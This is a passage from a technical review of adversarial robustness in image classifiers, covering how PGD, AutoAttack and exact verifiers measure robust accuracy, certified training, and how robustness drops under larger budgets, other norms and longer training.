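- De Jorge and colleagues (2022) add stronger noise, typically up to 2ε, before a step of length ε, and do not project the result back into the cube. This keeps some robustness to PGD at larger budgets, at no extra cost.
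- Other methods add a penalty to the training loss when the network is far from linear near the image. They help at budgets where noise alone is not enough.
- De Palma and colleagues borrow a technique from certified training. For each layer, they compute a range that contains every value an allowed perturbation could produce, and penalise the network if the ranges permit a high loss.

The last method prevented the collapse in the settings researchers commonly use to study it. In some of them, it matched or beat five-step PGD training while using only single-step attacks. It did relatively better with shallow networks and long training. De Palma and colleagues also devised a penalty that takes less compute, requiring one extra pass through the network.

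We therefore can't conclude anything from the phrase "adversarially trained" until we know which attack the training used. Training with several steps of PGD produces networks that are closer to linear near each image, which makes gradients more useful for attacking them and PGD results more credible.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to find the right settings for every network. It runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

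| Attack | How it works | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps, with a step size that adapts | Badly chosen step sizes |
| Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | Flat cross-entropy loss |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary to each of nine wrong classes | Errors that loss-raising attacks miss |
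| Square Attack | Makes random changes in square patches and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries | Missing or misleading gradients |

On CIFAR-10, each image has nine wrong classes, and an attack can target each one separately. This helps because an untargeted attack may move towards the class that looks closest at first and get stuck, even though an allowed perturbation could reach another class.

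Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For all but two, it found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten points lower. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. That caution is necessary. The MeanSparse networks, for example, did well under AutoAttack, but their scores on RobustBench later fell.

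### How far the PGD figure falls

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for the same network under several attacks, so the attacks can be compared directly. The network is an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, and the budget is 8/255. The paper also tests A3, an added module that rescales some of the network's internal values. The last column is for the network trained with A3 but tested with the module switched off.

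| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | With A3 | A3 switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 84.37% | 85.11% |
| Single step | 56.96% | 62.43% | 57.78% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 58.66% | 51.56% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% | 48.87% |
| Margin loss, 30 steps | 48.19% | 52.33% | 51.62% |
| Worst of the above for each image | 46.05% | 51.04% | 48.73% |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | 46.72% |

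For ordinary adversarial training, 20-step PGD overestimates robust accuracy by 4.84 points compared with AutoAttack. About one in ten of the images on which PGD failed did have an adversarial example. Increasing PGD to 100 steps finds adversarial examples for a third of these images. The margin-loss attack is weaker overall than 100-step PGD, but it succeeds on some images where PGD fails, so combining the attacks lowers accuracy more than any one of them does alone. For a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, the gap is 3.40 points, with 51.58% accuracy under PGD and 48.18% under AutoAttack.

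With A3 the gap grows to 11.38 points, because switching the module on adds 7.10 points of accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 0.71 under the margin loss and 0.56 under AutoAttack (last two columns). At test time, A3 therefore mostly obstructs PGD with cross-entropy loss, although its designers deliberately kept it differentiable to avoid masking gradients. The network trained with A3 is still 3.00 points more accurate than the ordinary one under AutoAttack, compared with 9.54 points under 20-step PGD.

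PGD can even rank two networks in the wrong order. In the same comparison, adding CIFS, an older module, raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.12% to 51.30% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 43.65%.

### What an evaluator should check

Each failure leaves traces that an evaluator can look for. The following checks draw on the advice of Athalye and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues, and Carlini and colleagues:

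1. Increase the number of steps, and try several step sizes, until accuracy stops falling.
2. Restart from several random points.
3. Use a margin loss as well as cross-entropy, and aim at each wrong class in turn.
4. Raise the budget. Accuracy should keep falling, and an attacker with no limit should succeed on every image.
5. Run attacks that ought to be weaker. A single step, perturbations computed on another network, or 100,000 random points should not find errors where PGD finds none.
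6. Run a gradient-free attack on the complete network, including any processing of the image.
7. Design an adaptive attack for whatever is new about the defence.

Thermometer encoding fails the fifth check. Perturbations computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack cut it only to 80%. A defence that combines many networks through an error-correcting code fails the fourth check. It appeared to keep nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5. That budget is enough to turn every picture the same grey, so no classifier should get more than about 10% right. The defence's designers had reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to less than 5% by removing some numerically unstable steps from the gradient calculation, changing the loss and restarting the attack.

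Software can detect some of the faults that make PGD attacks fail. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, tested whether larger networks are more robust, since earlier studies disagreed. They suspected that failed attacks might explain the disagreement, so they ran AutoAttack and Indicators of Attack Failures, a package that looks for known faults in PGD runs. The package found no faults, and the larger networks were more robust.

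The last check, an adaptive attack, is the hardest to automate because it has to be designed around how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers have tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so there is no reason to expect the default settings to suit a new one. For example, the defence in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) runs each image through an adversarially trained network twice. The first pass predicts the class, and the second keeps only the neurons that matter most for that class. An attacker can target the first prediction, because getting it wrong makes the second pass useless. When Kulkarni and Weng tested such adaptive attacks, the largest gain from their defence was 1.5 points, down from 3.4 under standard white-box attacks.

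Adversarial training against PGD does well on these checks for unusable gradients. Athalye and colleagues note that the evaluation by Mądry and colleagues included all of the checks, and found no reason to doubt the reported results when they attacked the defence themselves. However, passing the checks does not prove that a network is robust.

### Loss curves as a diagnostic

Durgule tested whether an evaluator can judge an attack by how the loss rises from step to step. He used small networks that classify images of clothing. Two of them were adversarially trained, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. He recorded 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

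The two networks had similar average loss curves, with final values of 0.388 and 0.440, a difference of about 12.5%. Yet at a budget of 0.2, one network kept 8.35% accuracy and the other kept 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness, and that the step at which each image first fails is more informative.

The comparison is weak because he recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks kept 73.0% and 75.3%, so we would expect similar curves. The curves do not predict what happens at twice that budget, but they are consistent with the networks' similar robustness at 0.1. His results for gradient direction are more informative, because they show that steady gradients are a poor sign of robustness. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for one network and 0.198 for the other, although the two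 were almost equally robust at that budget.

The failure step cannot reveal masked gradients either, because it has no value for an adversarial example that PGD misses. Loss curves are more useful for finding faults in the attack. If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps. If the loss swings up and down, as it did for k-Winners-Take-All, the gradient is probably misleading. A smooth curve that levels off shows only that the search has converged, possibly to a local maximum where the loss is low.

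## How close does PGD come to the true risk where it can be computed?

On one small adversarially trained MNIST network, PGD found errors on 9.03% of the test images, while the true figure, calculated exactly, was 9.74%. PGD does worse at larger perturbation budgets, and on one network it missed more than 40% of the errors an attacker could cause. This comparison can't be made for the large networks on the leaderboards, because exact methods take too long and faster methods usually prove nothing.

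### How a verifier settles one image

Most image classifiers use an operation called a ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. Once we know which ReLUs are on (positive input) and which are off, the network is a linear function, and finding its lowest score over the allowed images is easy. The full problem is harder because changing the image can switch ReLUs on and off.

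Take a picture with two pixel values, both 0.5, and a budget of 0.1, so that each can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The network has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

and answers "cat" if the score s = 0.25 − h₁ − h₂ is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The unaltered picture scores 0.25. A verifier can check the four on/off combinations one at a time:

| h₁ | h₂ | Score | Lowest allowed score |
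|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| on | off | 1.25 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.05 |
| off | on | 0.25 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.05 |
| on | on | 1.25 − 2x₁ | 0.05 |

The lowest score is 0.05, so no allowed change makes the network output "dog". If the constant were 0.15 instead of 0.25, the lowest score would be −0.05, and the verifier would return an adversarial example such as (0.6, 0.5). A single run of PGD would miss it a quarter of the time, because both neurons are off in a quarter of the allowed square, and a run that starts there has zero gradient and never moves.

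Listing combinations is hopeless for a larger network. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, instead wrote the problem as a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with output h, whose input z lies between l and u, they add a variable a that is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off:

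h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. Further constraints keep the pixels within the budget and require some wrong class to score higher than the correct one. Any solution is an adversarial example, so a proof that no solution exists certifies that there is no adversarial example within the budget.

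A solver saves work by first letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its lowest score is never above the true one because its constraints still allow everything the real network can do. In the example, the relaxed score is −0.05, so the true lowest score could still be positive or negative, and the solver branches on the first neuron. With h₁ off, the relaxed score is 0.05, so that case needs no further branching. With h₁ on, it is still −0.05, so the solver also branches on the second neuron, and both remaining cases give 0.05.

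### Why exact answers stop at small networks

If an attacker can switch n ReLUs on or off, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. One of the adversarially trained MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested has 4,804 ReLUs. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, quick preliminary bounds show that the attacker cannot change the state of about 4,258 of them for an average image. The other 546 still allow up to about 10¹⁶⁴ combinations. The solver never had to branch for at least half of the images, but it worked through 50,360 subproblems for one of them. It took an average of 136 seconds per image.

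Training affects the computing time as much as network size does. A network of the same design that was trained to be easy to certify had 121 undecided ReLUs and took 3.5 seconds per image. The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLUs but took 15 seconds, again because training for certification had left fewer than 2,000 undecided. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs, and adversarial training with PGD does nothing specific to keep that number small.

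### The smallest perturbation that works

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used an exact verifier to check how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbation that causes an error. They trained two MNIST networks with 24 neurons in each hidden layer and fewer than 100 in total. They trained one in the ordinary way, to 97% accuracy, and the other with the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. For each of ten test images, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 tasks per network and norm.

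Each task began with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which uses gradients, like PGD, but tries to minimise the size of the perturbation instead of working within a fixed budget. A verifier called Reluplex then checked whether a smaller perturbation would do. Repeating this in a binary search narrowed the minimum down to within 0.001. The table covers the tasks on which Reluplex finished. (The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.)

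| Network and norm | Tasks finished | Average found by attack | Average true minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

In the ℓ∞ norm, the attack came equally close to the minimum on both networks. If adversarial training had mainly hidden errors from gradient-based attacks, the gap should have been wider on the adversarially trained network. A gap of this size affects robust accuracy only when an image's nearest error is just inside the budget. For example, with a budget of 0.20, the attack fails if the smallest perturbation it finds has size 0.21, even if one of size 0.19 exists.

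Some misses were much larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, and for a picture of a 9 on the adversarially trained network the differences ranged from 21% to 47%. The gradient had initially led the search away from the best perturbation. Taking random steps before the search did not help much, so restarts would not reliably fix this.

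Reluplex finished on both networks for 35 ℓ∞ tasks. Across these tasks, adversarial training raised the average minimum adversarial distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Since these are true minimums, no attack can find a smaller distortion on these tasks, and the improvement cannot come from gradient masking. In 7 of the 35 tasks, however, adversarial training reduced the minimum, by an average of 12.8%.

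We can't convert the factor of 4.2 directly into a reduction in risk, because it averages over individual targets, while an image's robustness depends on the nearest of its nine wrong classes. The 35 cases also come from at most ten images and include only those that Reluplex could finish.

### Exact error and PGD error

Tjeng and colleagues computed the true adversarial risk on complete test sets. In the table, "certifiable" marks networks trained with a linear relaxation like the one above to make proofs easy. A range means the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images. The last column leaves out images that the network gets wrong without any perturbation, since finding those errors doesn't require PGD.

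| Network | Budget | Error, no attack | Error under PGD | True error | Attack-caused errors PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD-trained, fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| MNIST, PGD-trained, convolutional | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3–50% |
| MNIST, certifiable | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, certifiable | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
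| MNIST, certifiable | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, certifiable | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, certifiable | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| CIFAR-10, certifiable | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

The first row is the only exact result for an adversarially trained network. PGD missed adversarial examples for 71 of the 10,000 test images, so fewer than 1% of the images on which PGD failed had an adversarial example within the budget. The result for the convolutional network is less informative because the solver left 3% of the images undecided. If all of those have adversarial examples, PGD missed half of the errors an attacker could cause.

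PGD was most likely to miss an image's adversarial examples when the nearest one was almost at the edge of the budget, probably because only a small part of the allowed set is then misclassified and few starting points lead there. This pattern also fits the results of Carlini, Katz and colleagues, whose attack typically found adversarial examples about a tenth farther away than the nearest one.

For this reason, the first row probably makes PGD look better than it is. Its network was trained against perturbations of up to 0.15 but tested only up to 0.1, so training focused most on errors beyond the tested budget. The leading CIFAR-10 networks are trained and tested at the same budget, 8/255, so more of their remaining errors may lie just inside it, where PGD is weakest.

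Better settings reduce these misses but do not eliminate them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points. An exact solver found a perturbation within the same budget of 0.1 that made the network classify the image as a 2.

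### Why cheaper proofs fail

Interval bound propagation, one of the cheapest ways to overestimate a network's possible outputs, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. If a layer computes Wz + b and its inputs lie within r of μ, then

centre of the outputs = Wμ + b, radius of the outputs = |W|r

where |W| is W with every weight made positive. At a ReLU, the method applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

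In the two-neuron example, interval bounds put both h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 0.2, which gives a lower bound on the score of 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15. The score cannot fall that low, because h₁ reaches 0.2 only if x₂ is 0.6, and h₂ only if x₂ is 0.4. The method bounds each neuron separately, ignoring that both depend on the same pixel, so it cannot certify this network even though the network is robust.

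This error can grow with every layer. Consider a linear layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2). Applying it twice gives back the original values, so ten such layers leave the input unchanged. But the intervals widen by a factor of √2 at each layer, so after ten layers they are 32 times too wide. The certified radius shrinks by the same factor, even though the network has gained no adversarial examples.

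Tjeng and colleagues measured how loose incomplete verifiers are on small MNIST networks with ordinary training. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the best of several verifiers certified less than half of the true minimum distance to an adversarial example. Because the exact distances were known, undiscovered adversarial examples cannot explain the gap.

The bounds were far looser for the PGD-trained networks of Gowal and colleagues. They gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, then fell back on a linear relaxation. For the ImageNet images, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, they used only interval bounds. "None" means they could not prove any bound better than the trivial one of 100% error.

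| Dataset and budget | PGD-trained: error under PGD | PGD-trained: proven limit on error | Interval-trained: error under PGD | Interval-trained: proven limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.34% | none | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 3.73% | none | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.95% | none | 65.23% | 67.96% |
| ImageNet 64 × 64, 1/255 | 70.03% | none | 90.88% | 93.87% |

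The first row alone allows the PGD-trained network's true error to be anywhere from 1.34% to 100%. If it were near 100%, PGD, with 200 steps and ten restarts, would have failed on almost every input that has an adversarial example, which never happened on the networks Tjeng and colleagues solved exactly. A failure of the proof method explains the 100% upper bound much better.

An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues separates the two explanations more directly. They took an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights to zero, along with a quarter of those in the second layer. The proven limit on its error fell from 30.81% to 18.26%. Yet the solver found adversarial examples for slightly more images than before, 15.03% compared with 14.36%. The network had become much easier to certify without becoming more robust to the attacks. (The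 two PGD-trained networks they verified had a penalty on large weights during training, which probably made them easier to verify too.)

### Networks trained to be verifiable

Training can also make loose bounds tighter. Gowal and colleagues add to the ordinary loss a term computed as if the correct class had the lowest score its interval allows and every other class had the highest. They start with a budget of zero and raise it gradually, because the intervals are too wide at first for training to work. For the resulting CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, interval bounds alone give an upper limit of 68.44% on the error, and the exact solver, which takes much more computation, lowers this only to 67.96%.

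With such networks, we can check an attack without solving every image exactly, because the share of images where it missed an adversarial example is at most the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared attack and certification results for two networks. Their method, AD-CERT, starts with a PGD-trained teacher and trains a student with the same seven-layer design. The student learns to give the teacher's answers even on attacked images, while an interval term keeps it verifiable. They tested both networks with AutoAttack and tried to certify them with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines fast bounds with branching.

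| Dataset and budget | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified | Student's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

For the CIFAR-10 student at 8/255, AutoAttack overstates robust accuracy by at most 0.85 points. The paper lists certified accuracy of about 0% for every teacher because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, so "few or none" would be a safer description.

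*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports a similar contrast on MNIST at a budget of 0.1 between two networks with nearly equal accuracy under attack. An adversarially trained network kept 98.95% accuracy under attack, but the verifier certified almost none of its images. A network trained with TAPS, one of the certified methods, kept 98.58%, and the verifier certified 98.52% of its images.

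Certified accuracy can fall as accuracy under attack rises. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, a method that copies the teacher's internal features, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CC-DIST had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). On TinyImageNet, reducing the weight of AD-CERT's interval term steadily raised accuracy under AutoAttack, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

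Limiting how fast the network's output can change also gives certificates. If moving the image by an ℓ2 distance d changes the list of logits by at most L·d, then L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. The correct class's lead over any other class shrinks by at most √2·L·d, so a lead of m certifies a radius of m/(√2·L). With L = 1, a lead of 0.4 certifies a radius of 0.28. Computing the certificate takes only one run of the network.

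Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, built a network of this kind and tested it with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

| ℓ2 budget | Certified | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
| 72/255 (0.28) | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 |
| 108/255 (0.42) | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |

The gaps are much wider than for AD-CERT. The certificate assumes that the correct class loses its lead at the maximum possible rate across the whole budget, so it becomes more pessimistic as the budget grows. But attacks also tend to miss more at larger budgets, and we can't tell from these figures how much each effect contributes.

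### Can we trust PGD on large networks?

Results on small networks provide some good reasons to trust strong attacks. In these networks, adversarial training moved the nearest errors further from the inputs and did not make them harder for a gradient-based attack to find. Where certificates are tight, accuracy under AutoAttack is within about three points of certified accuracy, even on CIFAR-10.

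The main weakness of this evidence is that exact results exist only for networks a solver can handle, which have few undecided ReLUs near each image. These networks have fewer linear pieces there, so their loss probably has fewer separate peaks where PGD can get stuck. Verifiers fail on large adversarially trained networks, which may also be harder to attack.

PGD could miss more adversarial examples on larger images, because small misclassified regions are harder to find in high dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 values, while an ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000. But more dimensions also give PGD more directions in which to leave a poor local maximum of the loss, so we cannot tell from the dimension alone whether it will miss more.

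PGD alone misses at least as large a share of errors on larger networks. For the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, AutoAttack succeeded on inputs where 20-step PGD failed, which proves that PGD missed at least 12% of the attack-caused errors. The figure for the small fully connected MNIST network was also 12%, but for the larger network 12% is only a minimum.

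AutoAttack causes errors on 19.97% of images for the network with the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench, leaving 73.71% accuracy. If it missed a fifth of the errors an attack could cause, as PGD did on the certifiable CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the true robust accuracy would be about 69%. The lack of a certificate does not rule out a true accuracy of zero, but AutoAttack would then have to be missing 79% of these errors. On the networks whose exact risk Tjeng and colleagues computed, PGD alone missed at most 43%, at a budget of 0.4.

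## How far does robustness drop outside the conditions of training?

An adversarially trained network is most robust under the conditions of its training. It can lose anything from a few points of robust accuracy to nearly all of it under a larger budget, in another norm or on a new kind of image. Most of these losses don't contradict the published results, which each cover one budget, one norm and one source of images. Two losses are more serious. An MNIST network was fooled by ℓ2 perturbations that PGD results had suggested it could withstand, and networks that train for too long become less robust on new images even at their training budget.

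### Larger budgets

Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes a network misclassify the image x, with d(x) = 0 if the network is already wrong. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is then

ρ(ε) = the share of images with d(x) > ε

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that evaluators should report the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget instead of one point on it. The true curve never rises, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If a measured curve rises, the attack has missed errors at the larger budget that it found at the smaller one.

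For the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which trained at a budget of 0.3, we can fill in four points:

| Budget | Accuracy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | Unaltered digits |
| 0.3 | 89.3% | Strongest PGD attack |
| 0.5 | at most 11.35% | Every digit can become the same grey |
| 1 | 0% | Every digit can become any other picture |

The last two rows follow from the budget alone. At 0.5, the network can be right about only one class, so its accuracy cannot exceed 11.35%, the share of the test set in the largest class, the ones. At 1, every image fails unless the network gives the same answer to all possible inputs.

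The curve loses less than 10 points up to the training budget and at least 77 points between 0.3 and 0.5. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD at other budgets and saw a sharp drop soon after 0.3. Adversarial training penalises errors inside the budget but does little to push errors further away once they are outside it. Durgule's two clothing classifiers fit this pattern. They were about equally robust at 0.1 but differed greatly at 0.2, presumably because only one had been trained at the larger budget. On CIFAR-10 the fall starts well inside the budget. The first robust network had already lost over 40 points by 8/255.

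Training at a larger budget is the obvious remedy, but it can fail completely. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, retrained the MNIST network at ten budgets and tested each version against PGD at its own budget:

| Training and test budget | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 95.53% | 92.65% | 91.14% | 11.35% | 10.28% |
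| Accuracy on unaltered digits | 99.38% | 99.00% | 98.16% | 11.35% | 10.28% |

From 0.4 upwards, the networks learned nothing. The 10,000 test digits include 1,135 ones and 1,028 sevens, so these are the scores of a network that always answers "1" or always answers "7". Sharma and Chen find this understandable because such large perturbations are plainly visible. However, one of the certifiable networks that Tjeng and colleagues solved exactly withstands every perturbation of size 0.4 on 51% of the digits, so the task is possible and the collapse is a failure of the training procedure.

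The shape of the curve also affects which network looks best at a given ε. If one network's accuracy starts higher but falls more steeply than another's, their curves cross. Scionis and colleagues found that moving ε away from the RobustBench budgets changed the rank of nearly every defence. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 defences moved by at least five places, and on ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten moved by at least two.

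Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. A single run estimates the size of that perturbation, d(x), for each image, and these estimates give the whole curve of accuracy against the perturbation budget ε. Defences are then ranked by the gap between their curves and the best accuracy of any tested defence at each budget. This removes the need to choose one ε, but it can also credit a network for accuracy at budgets so large that the right answer may have changed.

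### Other norms

Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack their MNIST network, on condition that no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen dropped the condition. Their attack, called EAD, looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Here f gets smaller as a wrong class pulls ahead, up to a chosen margin. Penalising the ℓ1 norm, ‖δ‖₁, favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. They computed the perturbations on three ordinary networks and then tried them on the robust one, without using its gradients. These are the results on 1,000 digits, with sizes averaged over the successful attacks:

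| Attack | Success rate | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, small margin | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, larger margin | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| Larger margin, no ℓ1 term | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| PGD | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

A budget of 0.3 per pixel allows an ℓ1 change of 235 and an ℓ2 change of 8.4 on a digit of 784 pixels. EAD succeeded on 94.5% of digits with about a seventh of that ℓ1 change and half of that ℓ2 change, because it concentrated the change. Its ℓ1 change of 34.3 equals that of switching about 34 pixels from black to white.

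This does not contradict the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues reported, since the largest pixel changes were far above 0.3. But Mądry and colleagues had also attacked the network with PGD under ℓ2 budgets, and reported "quite good accuracy" even at 4.5. EAD fooled the same network on almost every digit, using perturbations with an average ℓ2 size of 4.19. Only the averages are available, so we cannot count how many of these perturbations were within 4.5, but the two results are hard to reconcile unless PGD had missed many ℓ2 errors.

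Sharma and Chen conclude that the ℓ∞ norm is a poor measure of what people notice, because digits altered by EAD look cleaner than those altered by PGD when the largest pixel change is similar. They judged this by eye and did not test it on people.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study, tested 706 robust networks for colour images. The tests included six attacks that the networks had not been trained against. One uses a larger budget in the same norm and another uses a different norm. The other four have no norm limit, and include recolouring the image and bending it slightly. Average robust accuracy was lower under these attacks than under the attack each network was trained against, by 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 networks trained under ℓ∞, 22 for ImageNet networks and 42 for CIFAR-10 networks trained under ℓ2.

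The test was harsher for the ℓ2 networks. They were trained with a budget of 0.5 and then tested under a new norm, ℓ∞ at 8/255, which allows much larger total changes. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks were tested with an ℓ2 budget of only 0.5.

Robustness in the usual norms was also a poor predictor of robustness under the other four attacks. The network ranked 70th in the usual ranking had 53.8% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ and averaged 46.2% under the six unfamiliar attacks. The top-ranked network had 70.7% under ℓ∞ but averaged only 35.8% under the unfamiliar attacks. Researchers have tested these attacks less thoroughly than AutoAttack, so some of the high scores may come from attacks that failed.

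### Training against several norms at once

A defender who expects attacks in several norms can train against all of them. The simplest method attacks each image once per norm and averages the losses. With seven PGD steps in each of three norms, this takes about 24 passes through the network per batch, compared with 8 for one norm. Multi Steepest Descent, a baseline in *Generalist++* (2025), builds a single perturbation instead. At each step, it tries a move in each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

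The larger loss is in accuracy. The parts of an image that a network does best to rely on can depend on the norm. In a small example with two classes, pictures in the first class have one strong pixel with value 1 and 100 weak pixels with value 0.1, and pictures in the second class have the same values with a minus sign.

- An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can reverse every weak pixel but not the strong one, so a network that looks only at the strong pixel is perfectly robust.
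- An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can reverse the strong pixel but can only lower the sum of the weak ones from 10 to 8, so a network that adds up the weak pixels is perfectly robust.

No network can withstand both attackers, because they can produce the same picture from different classes. In this picture, the strong pixel is 1 and every weak pixel is −0.1. The ℓ∞ attacker can produce it from the first class by lowering each weak pixel by 0.2, and the ℓ1 attacker can produce it from the second class by raising the strong pixel by 2. The network gives the picture only one label, so one of the attacks succeeds.

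The conflict may be less sharp for real images, but experiments show a similar effect. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a PGD attack covering ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and found that robust test accuracy fell. Training on more images still reduced errors both with and without an attack. Part of the fall is unavoidable because the network now has to classify each image correctly under more kinds of perturbation.

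The way papers report these results can hide how far robustness drops. "Union" accuracy usually means the share of images that a network classifies correctly under the attacks in every norm, so it cannot exceed the network's lowest accuracy in any single norm. *Generalist++* instead defines it as the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies under AutoAttack. If a network has 50% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 65% under ℓ2, the average is 57.5%, but the share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks could be anywhere from 15% to 50%.

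### Robust overfitting

Robustness can also fail to carry over from the training images to new ones of the same kind. With longer training, ordinary networks usually improve on new images or at least do not get much worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks get much worse. They repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and attacked the test images with ten-step PGD throughout. Accuracy under attack peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. It then fell while the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing. They call this robust overfitting, which is separate from the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training.

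The table gives accuracy under PGD on test images. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and budget | Best during training | End of training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
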